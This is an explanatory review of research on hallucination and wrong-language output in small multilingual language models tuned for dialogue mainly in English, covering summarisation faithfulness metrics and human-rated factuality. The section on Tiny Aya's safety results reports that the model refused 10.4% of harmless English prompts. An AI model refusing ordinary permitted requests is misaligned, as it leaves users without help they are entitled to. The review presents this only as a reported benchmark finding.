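# Hallucination in small multilingual language models fine-tuned for dialogue in one language

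## What happens when a multilingual model learns dialogue in one language

A multilingual language model is a neural network trained on text in many languages. Developers turn it into a chat assistant with a second, much shorter round of training on example conversations, which are very often all in English. People then use the assistant in other languages, such as Portuguese, Hindi or Swahili. Every such assistant sometimes hallucinates, meaning it produces fluent text that is false or that nothing in its source material supports. The effect of training on conversations in one language on hallucination in the others is less clear. This matters most for small models, here those with roughly 0.6 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), because a university group or a small company can retrain them and often has English data for it.

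### From raw text to conversation

Training starts with pretraining. The network processes a very large collection of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each token that comes next in the text. The resulting base model continues text well, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

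Languages have very unequal shares of pretraining data. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich, 2023) reports that 89.7% of the documents in the pretraining data for Llama 2, a model family from Meta, are English, 0.17% are German and 0.02% are Bulgarian. BLOOM, which was built for multilingual use, covers 46 natural languages. A low-resource language is one with little digital text and little labelled data, though in practice the label depends on the model, since plenty of Greek text exists but Llama 2's pretraining data contains hardly any.

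Dialogue fine-tuning comes next. Papers also call it instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning. The data are pairs of a user message *x* and a good reply *y*, and the prediction task stays the same as before. Training lowers the quantity

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

which is small when the model gives high probability to each token of the reply, given the message and the reply so far. (Some recipes count the tokens of the user's message as well.) Nothing in the formula refers to truth. Nothing in it refers to any language besides the one in the data either, the tuning language. Whatever the model does afterwards in an untuned language, one that it may have met in pretraining but not in the conversations, it does by cross-lingual transfer: a behaviour learned in one language carries over to another. Transfer is "zero-shot" when training included no examples in the second language.

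Full fine-tuning updates every parameter in a model, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. For a d × d weight matrix W, LoRA trains a d × r matrix B and an r × d matrix A, with r much smaller than d. The model then computes with W + (α/r)BA, where α is a fixed scaling factor. If d = 4,096 and r = 8, this means training 65,536 numbers per matrix instead of about 16.8 million. In *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) used LoRA with r = 8, and training a 7-billion-parameter model took 15 to 20 hours on four consumer graphics cards. Their full fine-tuning took about a day on four data-centre accelerators.

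Most instruction datasets are limited to English, as *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (Shaham, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) points out, and natural conversations are hard to collect for every language. Machine translation is a cheap way to fill the gap, but it introduces errors and can spoil a task altogether. For example, an exercise in correcting English grammar may no longer contain a mistake once it is translated into Finnish. If each language gets a full dataset, the computing cost also grows in proportion to the number of languages. A team that can rely on transfer between languages avoids this extra collection, translation and computing.

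### Kinds of failure

For example, a user in Brazil might write in Portuguese to a model whose dialogue training was entirely in English. If she asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Sydney" in good Portuguese, it has made a factual error, a statement that is false about the world. If she asks for a summary of a news item about a tram line with 12 stops and the summary says 14, the output is unfaithful because the text she supplied does not support it. It would be unfaithful even if the newspaper had miscounted and the line really had 14 stops. Both errors are hallucinations. If the model tells her in English that the capital is Canberra, the answer is true but is wrong-language output.

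Ethically problematic output is a separate matter from hallucination because it need not contain anything false. A model might insult the user (toxic text), give accurate instructions for stealing a car (harmful compliance), or rank two equally qualified job applicants by their surnames (biased judgement). The usual measure of harmful compliance is the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing.

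A hallucination rate is the share of tokens, claims or whole answers that an evaluator judges to be hallucinated, and it means little unless the unit is stated. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a well-calibrated model is correct on about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence.

### How much of the ability carries over

The early experiments on one-language tuning measured whether replies were good in languages the model had not been tuned on, and only indirectly whether those replies were true.

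Shaham and colleagues, at Google and Tel Aviv University, ran the broadest test. They fine-tuned 12 versions of PaLM 2-S, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages. Google has not published the model's size, so it may not be small by this report's definition. Each version learned from the same 4,640 instruction–reply pairs in a different language. One used the English originals, and the others used machine translations into Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Estonian, Finnish, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Russian, Spanish or Swahili. Every version then answered 617 test instructions in all 12 languages.

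A larger PaLM 2 model served as judge. It compared two replies to the same instruction, one from the version under test and one from the version tuned in the test language, and then compared them again in reverse order. The version under test earned 1 point for winning both comparisons, 0.5 for a split decision and 0 for losing both. Its score is the average of these points as a percentage, so 50 means it did as well as the version tuned in the test language.

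Transfer was partial and widespread. The model tuned on Hindi had the lowest average score but still scored above 30 in 9 of the 11 other languages. Tuning on English gave the highest average, and Italian and Spanish were also consistently high. A language's share of the pretraining data correlated only weakly (0.22) with how well tuning in it transferred to other languages. In a side experiment on seven Slavic languages, a shared script or mutual intelligibility made no clear difference. Slovak, which Czech speakers largely understand, transferred to Czech less well than the other languages did.

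When Shaham and colleagues replaced 40 of the English examples, about 1% of the set, with examples spread over the other 11 languages, scores in those languages rose substantially. Using a similarly small number of examples from only five of those languages also raised scores in the remaining six. With the total number of examples held constant, tuning on up to four languages brought the average score in languages not used for tuning to almost 50.

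These are preference scores, and a judge can prefer a well-organised reply even if it contains a wrong date. The judge agreed with human annotators in 75% (Hebrew) to 79.5% (English) of cases, which is decent evidence that the scores reflect general quality but only weak evidence that they reflect factual accuracy.

PaLM 2 had seen a great deal of non-English text. Kew and colleagues studied a harder case, Llama 2 7B, whose pretraining data was nine-tenths English, and varied the number of fine-tuning languages. Their first dataset held 3,200 English conversations from OpenAssistant, a collection written by volunteers. For each later dataset, they replaced another 200 English conversations with 200 in a new language, adding Spanish, Russian, German, Chinese and French in turn. The final dataset covered six languages and was 31.25% non-English. They fine-tuned a model on each dataset with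 LoRA and tested it on five tasks.

GPT-3.5 graded the helpfulness of replies to 300 open-ended dialogue prompts in 16 languages, on a scale from 1 to 6. English scores stayed flat as tuning languages were added. In languages fairly well represented in Llama 2's pretraining data, scores jumped when Spanish was added to the English tuning data and levelled off at three tuning languages. Including the tested language in the tuning data made no substantial difference. Llama 2 70B needed only two tuning languages in most cases, and Llama 3 8B behaved similarly. The number of languages mattered more than the number of examples. With the non-English part fixed at 400 conversations, spreading it over more languages helped more than adding conversations in languages already present.

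Performance on sentence simplification followed the same curve when the instructions were in the sentence's language. Performance improved slightly on finding an answer in a given passage, but did not improve consistently on multiple-choice common-sense questions or on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The way these tasks were scored explains much of this pattern, I would expect any reader of the method section to conclude.

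Kew and colleagues gave the lowest helpfulness mark to any reply in the wrong language, and they multiplied simplification scores by the share of outputs in the right language. Multiple-choice tasks carry no such penalty because the answer is only a letter. The tasks that gained most are therefore those that penalize a model for wrongly answering in English, and much of the gain may come from choosing the right language more often, without any gain in knowledge. Kew and colleagues similarly suggest that pretraining supplies the knowledge and that a few multilingual examples teach the model a simple mapping from input language to output language.

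Llama 2 had been trained on very little Greek, Hindi or Icelandic, and scores in these languages stayed low whatever the fine-tuning mix. The replies looked convincing and passed automatic language identification, but the researchers read them and found that most were nonsense.

Chen and colleagues added the comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. They took Alpaca, a set of 52,000 English instruction–reply pairs generated by a larger model, and machine-translated it into Bulgarian, Czech, Chinese, German, Finnish, French, Russian and Spanish. They tuned a separate model for each language and, with the same total compute, a single model on all nine languages. They also tuned two models with only as much compute as one monolingual model, one on the English data alone and the other on a random sample of the nine-language data of the same size. Native speakers translated 50 test prompts,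 and GPT-3.5 scored each reply from 1 to 3, for a maximum of 150 points per language. Replies in the wrong language got 0.

When Chen and colleagues used LoRA to tune five base models of about 7 billion parameters in six languages, they counted only 2 cases out of 30 in which the monolingual model beat the multilingual one, both with LLaMA (the predecessor of Llama 2), in Russian and Chinese. That count slightly favors multilingual tuning, because it leaves out BLOOM 7.1B in English, which scored 122.0 after English-only tuning and 113.0 after multilingual tuning. Human raters reversed the order, giving the English-only model 111.5 and the multilingual model 119.5. The team ran each training once and tested on 50 prompts, so gaps of around ten points deserve little weight.

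With full fine-tuning, however, separate monolingual models generally did better than the multilingual one for BLOOM models with fewer than 1.7 billion parameters and for the one with 7 billion.

Tuning only on English produced much larger differences. English-tuned models kept reasonable scores in Spanish and French but scored very low in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese, except that a fully fine-tuned BLOOM was not far behind in Chinese. Models tuned on the small nine-language sample, with the same compute, were far more robust. Results for Bengali and Norwegian, which were not in any tuning set, again depended on the tuning method. With LoRA, English-tuned BLOOM did much worse than the multilingual versions, while with full fine-tuning it came close to them or beat them. Chen and colleagues warn that the Norwegian scores were low enough to be an outlier. Still, a result about English-only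 tuning with LoRA may not hold with full fine-tuning, even for the same base model.

### A correct answer in the wrong language

In one exchange from the Chinese test, the user asks in Chinese for help with planning a wedding, and the model offers help and asks a sensible question back, all in English. GPT-3.5 gave this reply 3 out of 3, even though its instructions required the reply to match the user's language, so Chen and colleagues needed a separate automatic language check. When they compared scores before and after the check, English-only models lost far more points than models from any other recipe, because many of their replies were reasonable but in the wrong language.

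A judge that ignores language misses cases where the model answers in the wrong language, while a grader that looks for an exact French answer marks a correct English one as wrong. In *CoCo-CoLa* ("Correct Concept, Correct Language"), Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) introduced a measure that separates factual errors from language errors. They fine-tuned four small models, Llama 3.2 at 1 and 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, on Mintaka, a set of factual questions available in several languages. The models had to answer from memory. Training and test questions shared no facts, so correct answers had to draw on pretraining.

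For questions in French, the simplified form of the measure is

CoCo-CoLa ratio = correct answers in French / (correct answers in French + correct answers in English)

The simplified ratio uses only questions whose French and English answers differ, because many answers are names spelled the same in both languages and don't show which language the model chose. Rahmati and colleagues also report the share of questions with a correct answer in either language. The last column of the table is the product of the two, which is the share that a French-only grader would accept. Each cell gives the percentage for the English-tuned model first, then for the model tuned in the language of the question.

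| Model and question language | Correct in either language | CoCo-CoLa ratio | Correct in the question's language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B, French | 52.7 / 55.7 | 13.5 / 88.6 | 7.1 / 49.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, German | 49.3 / 57.0 | 19.6 / 89.3 | 9.7 / 50.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Portuguese | 60.8 / 42.9 | 11.5 / 90.7 | 7.0 / 38.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Hindi | 47.8 / 49.7 | 9.4 / 97.2 | 4.5 / 48.3 |

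On French questions, the English-tuned 1B model finds the right answer about as often as its French-tuned counterpart. A grader that accepts only answers in French would put its accuracy at 7%, which could wrongly suggest that English tuning had ruined its knowledge in French. In Portuguese, the English-tuned 8B model finds the right answer considerably more often than its Portuguese-tuned counterpart.

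The tendency to answer in English comes partly from pretraining. Before any tuning, Llama 3.2 1B gave only about half of its correct answers to French questions in French (a ratio of 49.4). English tuning strengthened this tendency while teaching the task. Further training on French, applied only to the last six of the English-tuned model's 16 layers, raised the ratio from 13.5 to 78.7, while training only the first five layers raised it to 44.6. Output language therefore seems to depend heavily on the final layers. Training these layers on just 200 examples per language raised the average ratio to between 78 and 87, depending on the model.

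Rahmati and colleagues tested short Mintaka answers in mostly European languages, using a single set of training settings. They note that a lower learning rate may weaken the bias. The problem also occurs in longer replies. Rahmati and colleagues cite a finding by Nadezhda Chirkova and Vassilina Nikoulina that Llama 2 13B, after tuning on English instructions, replied in a different language from the prompt in over 30% of cases, depending on the training settings. Chirkova and Nikoulina also found lower factual accuracy outside English, which is a separate problem.

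By contrast, Shaham and colleagues found on manual inspection that their models consistently replied in the language of the instruction, whichever language they had learned dialogue in. They suggest that PaLM 2's multilingual pretraining explains this. That is plausible for the contrast with LLaMA, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 4B, whose developers took steps to balance languages in pretraining, still had ratios between 9 and 19 after English tuning. These experiments also differ in training settings and type of question, and no one has varied these factors one at a time across all these models.

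Anyone counting hallucinations should record each answer's language and truth separately. Discarding wrong-language answers could bias the count, because the remaining questions may be easier or harder than those removed.

### Tuning a small model in many languages

By 2026 a small model no longer has to rely on transfer from English. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3.35-billion-parameter model from the company Cohere and its research group, with 70 languages in pretraining and dialogue data that cover the same regions of the world. Where conversations were missing, the team translated prompts and rewrote some to remove traces of translation or add local references. Three larger models then each drafted a reply in the target language, and one of them merged the best parts into a single answer. The fine-tuning took less than 24 hours on 16 data-centre processors.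 English still has the largest share of the data because some datasets exist only in English.

The main gain is more consistent quality across languages. On open-ended prompts in 66 languages, Tiny Aya Global, the general-purpose version, averaged 86.9 out of 100, with a standard deviation across languages of 6.2. Qwen3.5-4B, a more recent model from Alibaba, averaged 81.1 with a standard deviation of 18.3, and Gemma 3 4B averaged 77.6 with 24.9. The judge's score combines accuracy with fluency, coherence and instruction following, so it can't be converted into a hallucination rate. On the same prompts, 97.4% of Tiny Aya's lines were in the right language, compared with 96.4% of Qwen3.5-4B's. Qwen3.5-4B did better on a harder set, with 94.2% compared with Tiny Aya's 91.4%.

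Knowledge did not improve to the same extent. On Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 42 languages, Tiny Aya scored 44.9% and Qwen3.5-4B scored 54.8%.

Safety results varied more sharply by language. Salamanca and colleagues tested harmful requests in ten languages and found that Tiny Aya responded safely 87.0% of the time even in its weakest language. The older Qwen3-4B averaged 85.8% but dropped to 1.6% in Swahili, its worst language, where 91% of its responses were invalid (unusable text) and 7% were unsafe. The team concluded that its models are safest in languages that have examples in the fine-tuning data. But Tiny Aya was also somewhat overcautious, refusing 10.4% of harmless English prompts, compared with 3.6% for Gemma 3 4B.

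These results don't isolate the effect of the tuning languages, because the models Tiny Aya was compared with are also multilingual and had different pretraining, and the team reports no version of Tiny Aya tuned on English alone. On short questions about everyday life in 16 countries and regions, the models still generally answered more accurately when prompted in English than in the local language, with the widest gaps in Africa and South Asia. Among the Tiny Aya versions, the one specialised for South Asia was the most sensitive to the prompt language, which Salamanca and colleagues attribute to the high proportion of English in its training data.

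## Summarisers trained in English and run in other languages

Some of the earliest measurements of hallucination after training in one language come from summarisation. A summary should contain only what its document supports, so it can be checked against the document alone. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multilingual Summarisation*, Qiu, Ziser and colleagues (2023) trained summarisers in one language, ran them in others and built a metric to score the results. Newer models have long overtaken theirs, but few later studies test transfer between languages as directly.

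Experiments on summary faithfulness count statements that the document does not support, even true ones, and miss errors copied from the document. In free conversation there is usually no document, and the model has to answer from what it learned in pretraining. A model can summarise a Turkish article faithfully even if it learned very little about Turkey, so its faithfulness score is a poor estimate of how often it will give false answers to questions.

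### How mFACT scores a summary

In 2023 the existing faithfulness metrics focused on English. Some generate questions from a text and check whether the summary answers them. Others use an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another. Qiu and colleagues did not rebuild these tools for each language. Their metric, mFACT, carries the verdicts of several English metrics into other languages through machine translation:

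1. Several English metrics score a collection of English documents and their summaries.
2. Pairs with high scores become examples of faithful summaries, and pairs with low scores become examples of hallucinated ones.
3. A translation system converts each document and its summary into the target language. The label stays the same.
4. A classifier learns from the translated pairs to tell faithful summaries from hallucinated ones. Its score for a new summary, given the document in the same language, is the mFACT score.

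The third step assumes that a label is still correct after translation, which is often true. A summary with the wrong number of tram stops is still wrong when translated into Vietnamese. But the translator may garble a name in a faithful summary, and the classifier then learns from an unfaithful summary labelled as faithful. Such errors are probably more common in languages that machine translation handles badly, so mFACT is safer for comparing two systems in one language than for ranking languages.

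Length is another source of error, because Qiu and colleagues capped inputs at 512 tokens and many news articles are longer. If the text that supports a sentence was cut, the sentence can look invented even though it is correct. Tokenisers also split words into more pieces in some languages than in others, so the same cap can remove more of an article in those languages.

In the 2023 tests, mFACT detected hallucinations better than the alternatives. In *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*, Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022) had instead used a multilingual entailment model, which needs no translated verdicts. Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025) later trained evaluators on synthetic summaries in several languages in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, and reported better results than approaches based on machine translation. They also found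 that a model's skill as an evaluator in a language rises with its general ability in that language, so accuracy is still uneven across languages.

### Transfer from English, and a remedy

In the main experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained the summarisers on English documents and summaries, then had them summarise documents in six other languages. They also ran the transfer in the opposite direction, into English, where established English metrics could score the output directly. They concluded that hallucination, already a problem within one language, gets worse under cross-lingual transfer.

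Their remedy changes how much each training example counts. In ordinary fine-tuning every example has the same weight, including those whose summaries contain unsupported statements. Such examples are common. Joshua Maynez and colleagues found in 2020 that about 70% of the pairs in XSum, a widely used English news dataset, had summaries with hallucinated content, and checks of multilingual and cross-lingual datasets put the share at around 30%. Qiu and colleagues multiplied each example's loss by its faithfulness score:

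L = Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ

Here Lᵢ is the usual loss on example i and wᵢ is the faithfulness score of its summary. An example that scores 0.9 therefore contributes a gradient three times as large as it would with a score of 0.3.

The main baseline was MAD-X, a strong transfer method that trains one small add-on module for each language and another for the task, then swaps the language module when the model moves to a new language. Weighting the loss gave much better summary quality and faithfulness than MAD-X. Choosing training examples with one faithfulness score and grading the output with a related one is somewhat circular. But human evaluators also favoured the weighted models, so the models probably had not only learned to score well on the metric.

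The remedy adds no text in the target language. If it still reduces hallucination in that language, the change of language can't be the only cause. Some of the hallucination must come from habits the model learned from its training summaries, which transfer along with its ability to summarise.

### BLOOMZ-P3, Vicuna and Phoenix

After testing purpose-built summarisers, Qiu and colleagues used mFACT to compare three instruction-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters in four languages. They reported that the more data a model had seen in the target language, the more faithful its summaries were. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of English-only tuning.

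BLOOMZ-P3 is BLOOM trained further on P3, a collection of English tasks written as instructions. *Phoenix* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the backgrounds of the other two and also describes Chimera, a sister model that Qiu and colleagues did not include.

| Model | Starting point | Fine-tuning data | Languages of that data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ-P3 | BLOOM | Task instructions | English |
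| Vicuna | LLaMA | 70,000 conversations | Mainly English |
| Phoenix | BLOOMZ | 267,000 instructions and 189,000 conversations | More than 40 |
| Chimera | LLaMA | Same as Phoenix | More than 40 |

BLOOMZ-P3 and Phoenix share BLOOM's pretraining, so pretraining cannot explain a difference between them. But Phoenix started from BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM already fine-tuned on tasks in many languages, and was then fine-tuned on another 456,000 examples. Many of those examples were conversations, and many had replies written by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, while BLOOMZ-P3's fine-tuning data, P3, consists of conventional language tasks. Phoenix may be more faithful because of the languages in its data, the amount of data, or the quality or format of the replies.

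Vicuna is even harder to classify. Its tuning data was mostly English, like that of BLOOMZ-P3, but it came from user conversations, and its base model, LLaMA, was pretrained on a different mix of languages. Chen, Jiang and colleagues list no support for Chinese, Arabic, Japanese or Korean in LLaMA.

Chimera uses the same fine-tuning data as Phoenix but a different base model, LLaMA. Chen, Jiang and colleagues report that Chimera did far worse than Phoenix in languages outside the Latin script, which they attribute to the lack of such text in LLaMA's pretraining. Their scores are not a count of hallucinations, because GPT-4 rated answers to 100 questions for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The comparison still shows that pretraining can produce a large gap between two models with identical tuning data.

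The reported link could therefore be correct and still tell us little about the effect of the tuning language. "Data seen" includes pretraining data, and a language's share of that data can vary by orders of magnitude. A proper test would tune copies of one base model on the same examples in different languages, then count the unsupported claims in each copy's summaries. Shaham and colleagues tuned PaLM 2 this way, but they measured which replies a judge preferred rather than counting unsupported claims.

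Models tuned on English often reply in English even when the input is in another language. A classifier trained on Hindi documents with Hindi summaries cannot be relied on to judge an English summary of a Hindi article. The problem persists in newer work. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) separately analyses the English that language models produce when they should be summarising in another language.

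### More data in the target language can also hurt

*An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the simple rule that more data means fewer hallucinations. Wang, Meng and colleagues further tuned chat models on 19,530 summarisation examples in English, Czech, German, French, Chinese and Ukrainian, in which the document and the summary could be in different languages.

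Training improved the models' scores on the usual measures, but unsupported events and wrong details became more common in their summaries. ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a reference summary, rose from 21.5 to 37.7 for Llama 2 13B and from 22.9 to 38.0 for a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. Llama 2 13B also wrote in the requested language more often, in 98.7% of cases instead of 91.1%. Human evaluators checked 100 test examples and found that the share of summaries with unsupported events rose from 17% to 23% for Llama 2 and from 12% to 17% for Vicuna. The share with wrong details rose from 13% to 18% and from 8% to 16%, respectively, while errors about who or what was involved in an event became less common.

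With 100 summaries per model, chance could account for any one of these changes, though both models got worse on the same two counts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the reference summaries are the cause. Human writers add background that the document does not contain, and a model trained on their summaries may learn to add background of its own. This explanation fits the success of the loss weighting in 2023. Examples in the target language probably help only if their summaries are faithful.

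Arabic offers a looser test because several developers have built models specifically for it. *AraHalluEval* (2025) compared Arabic and multilingual models on Arabic summarisation. The Arabic models hallucinated somewhat less on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.161), so specialisation may bring a modest benefit or none. One Arabic model, Allam, was notably faithful, which suggests that the choice of model matters more than whether it was built for Arabic.

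### Size and language coverage in 2026

*Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (Ryu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how newer models summarise each of 200 English news articles in 24 other languages. A language model graded the summaries from 1 to 5. The table gives scores for summaries written directly in the target language, with consistency with the source first and fluency second. Three of the models are small, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is a larger model for comparison.

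| Model | High-resource languages | Mid-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 3.65 / 4.14 | 3.09 / 3.13 | 1.26 / 1.43 |
| Tiny Aya Global (3.35B) | 4.25 / 4.75 | 4.12 / 4.49 | 3.25 / 3.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.57 / 4.87 | 4.32 / 4.75 | 4.08 / 4.41 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.33 / 4.82 | 4.06 / 4.56 | 3.28 / 3.27 |

All four models are less faithful in low-resource languages, which broadly supports the 2023 result. In the Qwen family, the drop from high- to low-resource languages shrinks with model size, from 2.39 points at 2 billion parameters to 0.49 at 9 billion. Language coverage also seems to matter, since Tiny Aya, which covers 70 languages, nearly matches a model six times its size in the low-resource group. However, none of these models had English-only dialogue training, so the table doesn't show the effect of such training.

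The worst consistency score, Qwen3.5-2B's 1.26 in low-resource languages, may mostly reflect poor fluency. The model scored 1.43 for fluency in those languages and was barely producing usable text. Errors in readable summaries are more dangerous. For example, one source article mentioned a Scottish Cup semi-final. The German summary got this right, the Hungarian one called it the final, and the Turkish one changed the competition to a "Champions Cup".

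Ryu and colleagues tried to reduce such errors without retraining. They recorded the internal activations of Qwen3.5-2B while it summarised in English, removed a component associated with English itself, and steered the model towards what remained while it summarised in another language. Consistency rose from 3.05 to 3.25 in Korean and from 3.23 to 3.35 in Arabic, but fell from 1.34 to 1.19 in Georgian. English can help as a guide where the model already has a reasonable command of the other language, which it lacks in Georgian.

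Selecting content for a summary may transfer to other languages more easily than writing the summary. *LexLattice* (2026) describes an extractive summariser, which copies sentences unchanged from the document. After training on English alone, it came within 1.8 ROUGE-1 points of a Spanish-trained version on Spanish documents. ROUGE does not measure faithfulness, but a system that copies whole sentences has little opportunity to invent facts.

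Absolute hallucination rates remain quite uncertain even with the newest automatic judges. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) used two commercial models to check the same 1,000 summaries from BanSum, a Bengali dataset. GPT-5.2 found hallucinations in none of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found them in 25.5%. Comparison with human ratings showed that GPT-5.2 was too lenient, giving high marks to summaries with minor factual errors.

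A lenient judge can also hide differences between languages. In *Preserving What Matters* (2026), Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues report average hallucination scores between 9.95 and 10 out of 10 for three commercial models in English and nine other languages. They interpret this as a ceiling effect in the judge and warn against treating it as evidence about language. Some 2026 benchmarks, such as *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, instead train classifiers to mark individual unsupported tokens.

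## Llama 2 tuned on English instructions and tested in French, Portuguese and Russian

Open-ended chat, unlike summarisation, usually gives a model no document to follow. In *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024) tuned models on English instructions, gave them everyday requests in three other languages, and had people rate factual accuracy separately from fluency and choice of language. They also tuned the same base model on the English examples plus their translations, a control missing from the comparison of BLOOMZ-P3, Vicuna and Phoenix.

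Chirkova and Nikoulina, both at Naver Labs Europe in Grenoble, published this experiment at a conference in Tokyo in September 2024. Newer small models such as Qwen3.5 and Tiny Aya have since superseded Llama 2. The absolute scores therefore describe models that few developers would now choose, but the comparisons between differently tuned copies of one model are still useful.

### Seven models and thirty prompts

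The main model was Llama 2 13B, fully fine-tuned on Dolly, a set of 15,000 crowdsourced English instructions and replies from Databricks. Dolly covers tasks such as brainstorming, classification and question answering.

They then changed one thing at a time. For one model they replaced Dolly with LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully selected examples from sites such as StackExchange and WikiHow. For another they used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, and for a third they started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They tuned a fourth on Dolly plus machine translations of it. The last two started from Tower-7B, which is Llama 2 7B after further training on a balanced collection of text in ten languages. They tuned one of these on English Dolly and the other on the version with translations. The fair comparison for Tower-7B is therefore Llama 2 7B, not the main model.

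The test prompts came mostly from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for evaluating chat models. Chirkova and Nikoulina picked 25 types of task, such as writing an email or suggesting a recipe, and chose 113 instructions spread evenly over them. They translated these with Google Translate, and native or fluent speakers at their laboratory corrected the translations. Speakers at the laboratory also judged every model's replies to 30 of the prompts in each language, while GPT-3.5 judged the replies to all 113.

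Each reply received a mark of 0, 1 or 2 for each of helpfulness, correct language, fluency, factual accuracy, logical coherence and harmlessness. Under the instructions given to GPT-3.5, a reply gets a 2 for accuracy only if it has no factual errors and no inconsistencies with the context. The accuracy score therefore combines factual errors with unfaithfulness, and it is an average grade, not a hallucination rate. A mean of 1.5 could come from a model that makes a few mistakes in half its replies or from one that gets a quarter of them badly wrong.

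Chen and colleagues, and Kew and colleagues, had given the lowest mark to any reply in the wrong language. Chirkova and Nikoulina instead scored such replies only on whether the language was correct, so a true answer in English to a French question doesn't count as a factual error. But a model that often answers in English is then judged on fewer replies on the other measures, and these may be the easier ones.

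### Fluent replies with wrong facts

The table gives the average scores from human raters for the five models tuned only on English. "Other three" is the mean score across French, Portuguese and Russian.

| Model and tuning data | Factuality, English | Factuality, other three | Fluency, other three | Correct language, other three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 13B, Dolly | 1.80 | 1.46 | 1.81 | 1.87 |
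| Llama 2 13B, Dolly, LoRA | 1.80 | 1.29 | 1.76 | 1.87 |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 1.90 | 1.42 | 1.88 | 1.71 |
| Tower-7B, Dolly | 1.87 | 1.31 | 1.94 | 1.89 |
| Llama 2 13B, LIMA | 1.83 | 1.16 | 1.25 | 1.27 |

All five models were less accurate outside English. The main model's factuality fell by 0.34, while its fluency and choice of language stayed fairly close to the perfect 2.00 it scored in English. A French speaker would usually have received a readable reply in French, with little in the style to show that the facts were less reliable.

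The clearest example is the rules of games popular in the United States, which the main model explained well in English but often hallucinated in the other languages. The same weights produced all the replies, so the model had learned the rules in some form even when it failed to reproduce them in, say, Portuguese. It also made more calculation errors outside English.

The ability to follow instructions carried over much better. Chirkova and Nikoulina added extra conditions to some prompts, such as a scientific style or a given number of items. The replies met these conditions 62% of the time in English and 65% in Russian. Exceptions included requests to format the answer as a web page, which succeeded 57% of the time in English and 14% in Russian.

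The main model's helpfulness dropped from 1.77 in English to 1.35 in the other languages, partly because of factual errors and partly because some replies gave only obvious advice. One Russian reply told the user to install a window blind by following the instructions that came with it. Such a reply contains no factual error and could earn full marks for accuracy, so a model that gives vague answers can look more truthful than one that attempts a real answer.

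Chirkova and Nikoulina also published how often the human raters and GPT-3.5 gave each combination of marks, and adding these up gives a rough share of replies with factual errors. The human raters gave less than full marks for factuality to 10% of English replies, 38% of Russian, 49% of Portuguese and about 60% of French. These figures pool all seven models, with extra replies from the main one, so they don't describe any single model.

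Human raters scored the main model's factuality at 1.63 in Russian and 1.33 in French, most likely because the people who rated French were stricter, not because the model knew more in Russian. Its Russian was less fluent than its French (1.59 compared with 1.90), and GPT-3.5 scored its factuality almost equally in the two languages, at 1.65 in Russian and 1.66 in French. Differences between raters could also distort the gap between English and the other languages. GPT-3.5's scores offer a partial check because it judged every language, and they show a smaller drop for the main model, from 1.82 in English to 1.61 in the other languages.

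### How far GPT-3.5 and the human raters disagreed

The two kinds of judge agreed on the general pattern, and GPT-3.5 also found lower factuality outside English for all seven models. The judges agreed much less about individual replies, giving the same factuality mark to 72% of replies in English, 58% in Russian, 57% in Portuguese and 51% in French.

The English agreement figure overstates how well GPT-3.5 matched the human marks, because both judges gave most English replies a 2. If each had assigned marks at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on about 68% of the English replies, compared with 38% of the French ones. After accounting for chance agreement, GPT-3.5 was a weak guide to the human marks in every language.

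Human raters and GPT-3.5 sometimes disagreed widely. Human raters gave about 22% of French replies the lowest mark for factuality, and GPT-3.5 gave a third of those replies the highest. GPT-3.5 also rated the LIMA model's helpfulness outside English at 1.52, while human raters gave it 0.94. Chirkova and Nikoulina attribute this to GPT-3.5's known tendency to rate long replies higher, since the LIMA model tended to write them.

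The choice of judge can even reverse a conclusion. Chirkova and Nikoulina report that a more multilingual base model did not improve factuality. The human marks support this, with Tower-7B scoring 1.31 outside English and Llama 2 7B scoring 1.42. But GPT-3.5 rated Tower-7B higher, at 1.59 compared with 1.45. The human marks are more trustworthy for individual replies, although they cover only 30 prompts per language. It is therefore unclear whether Tower's extra pretraining improved factuality.

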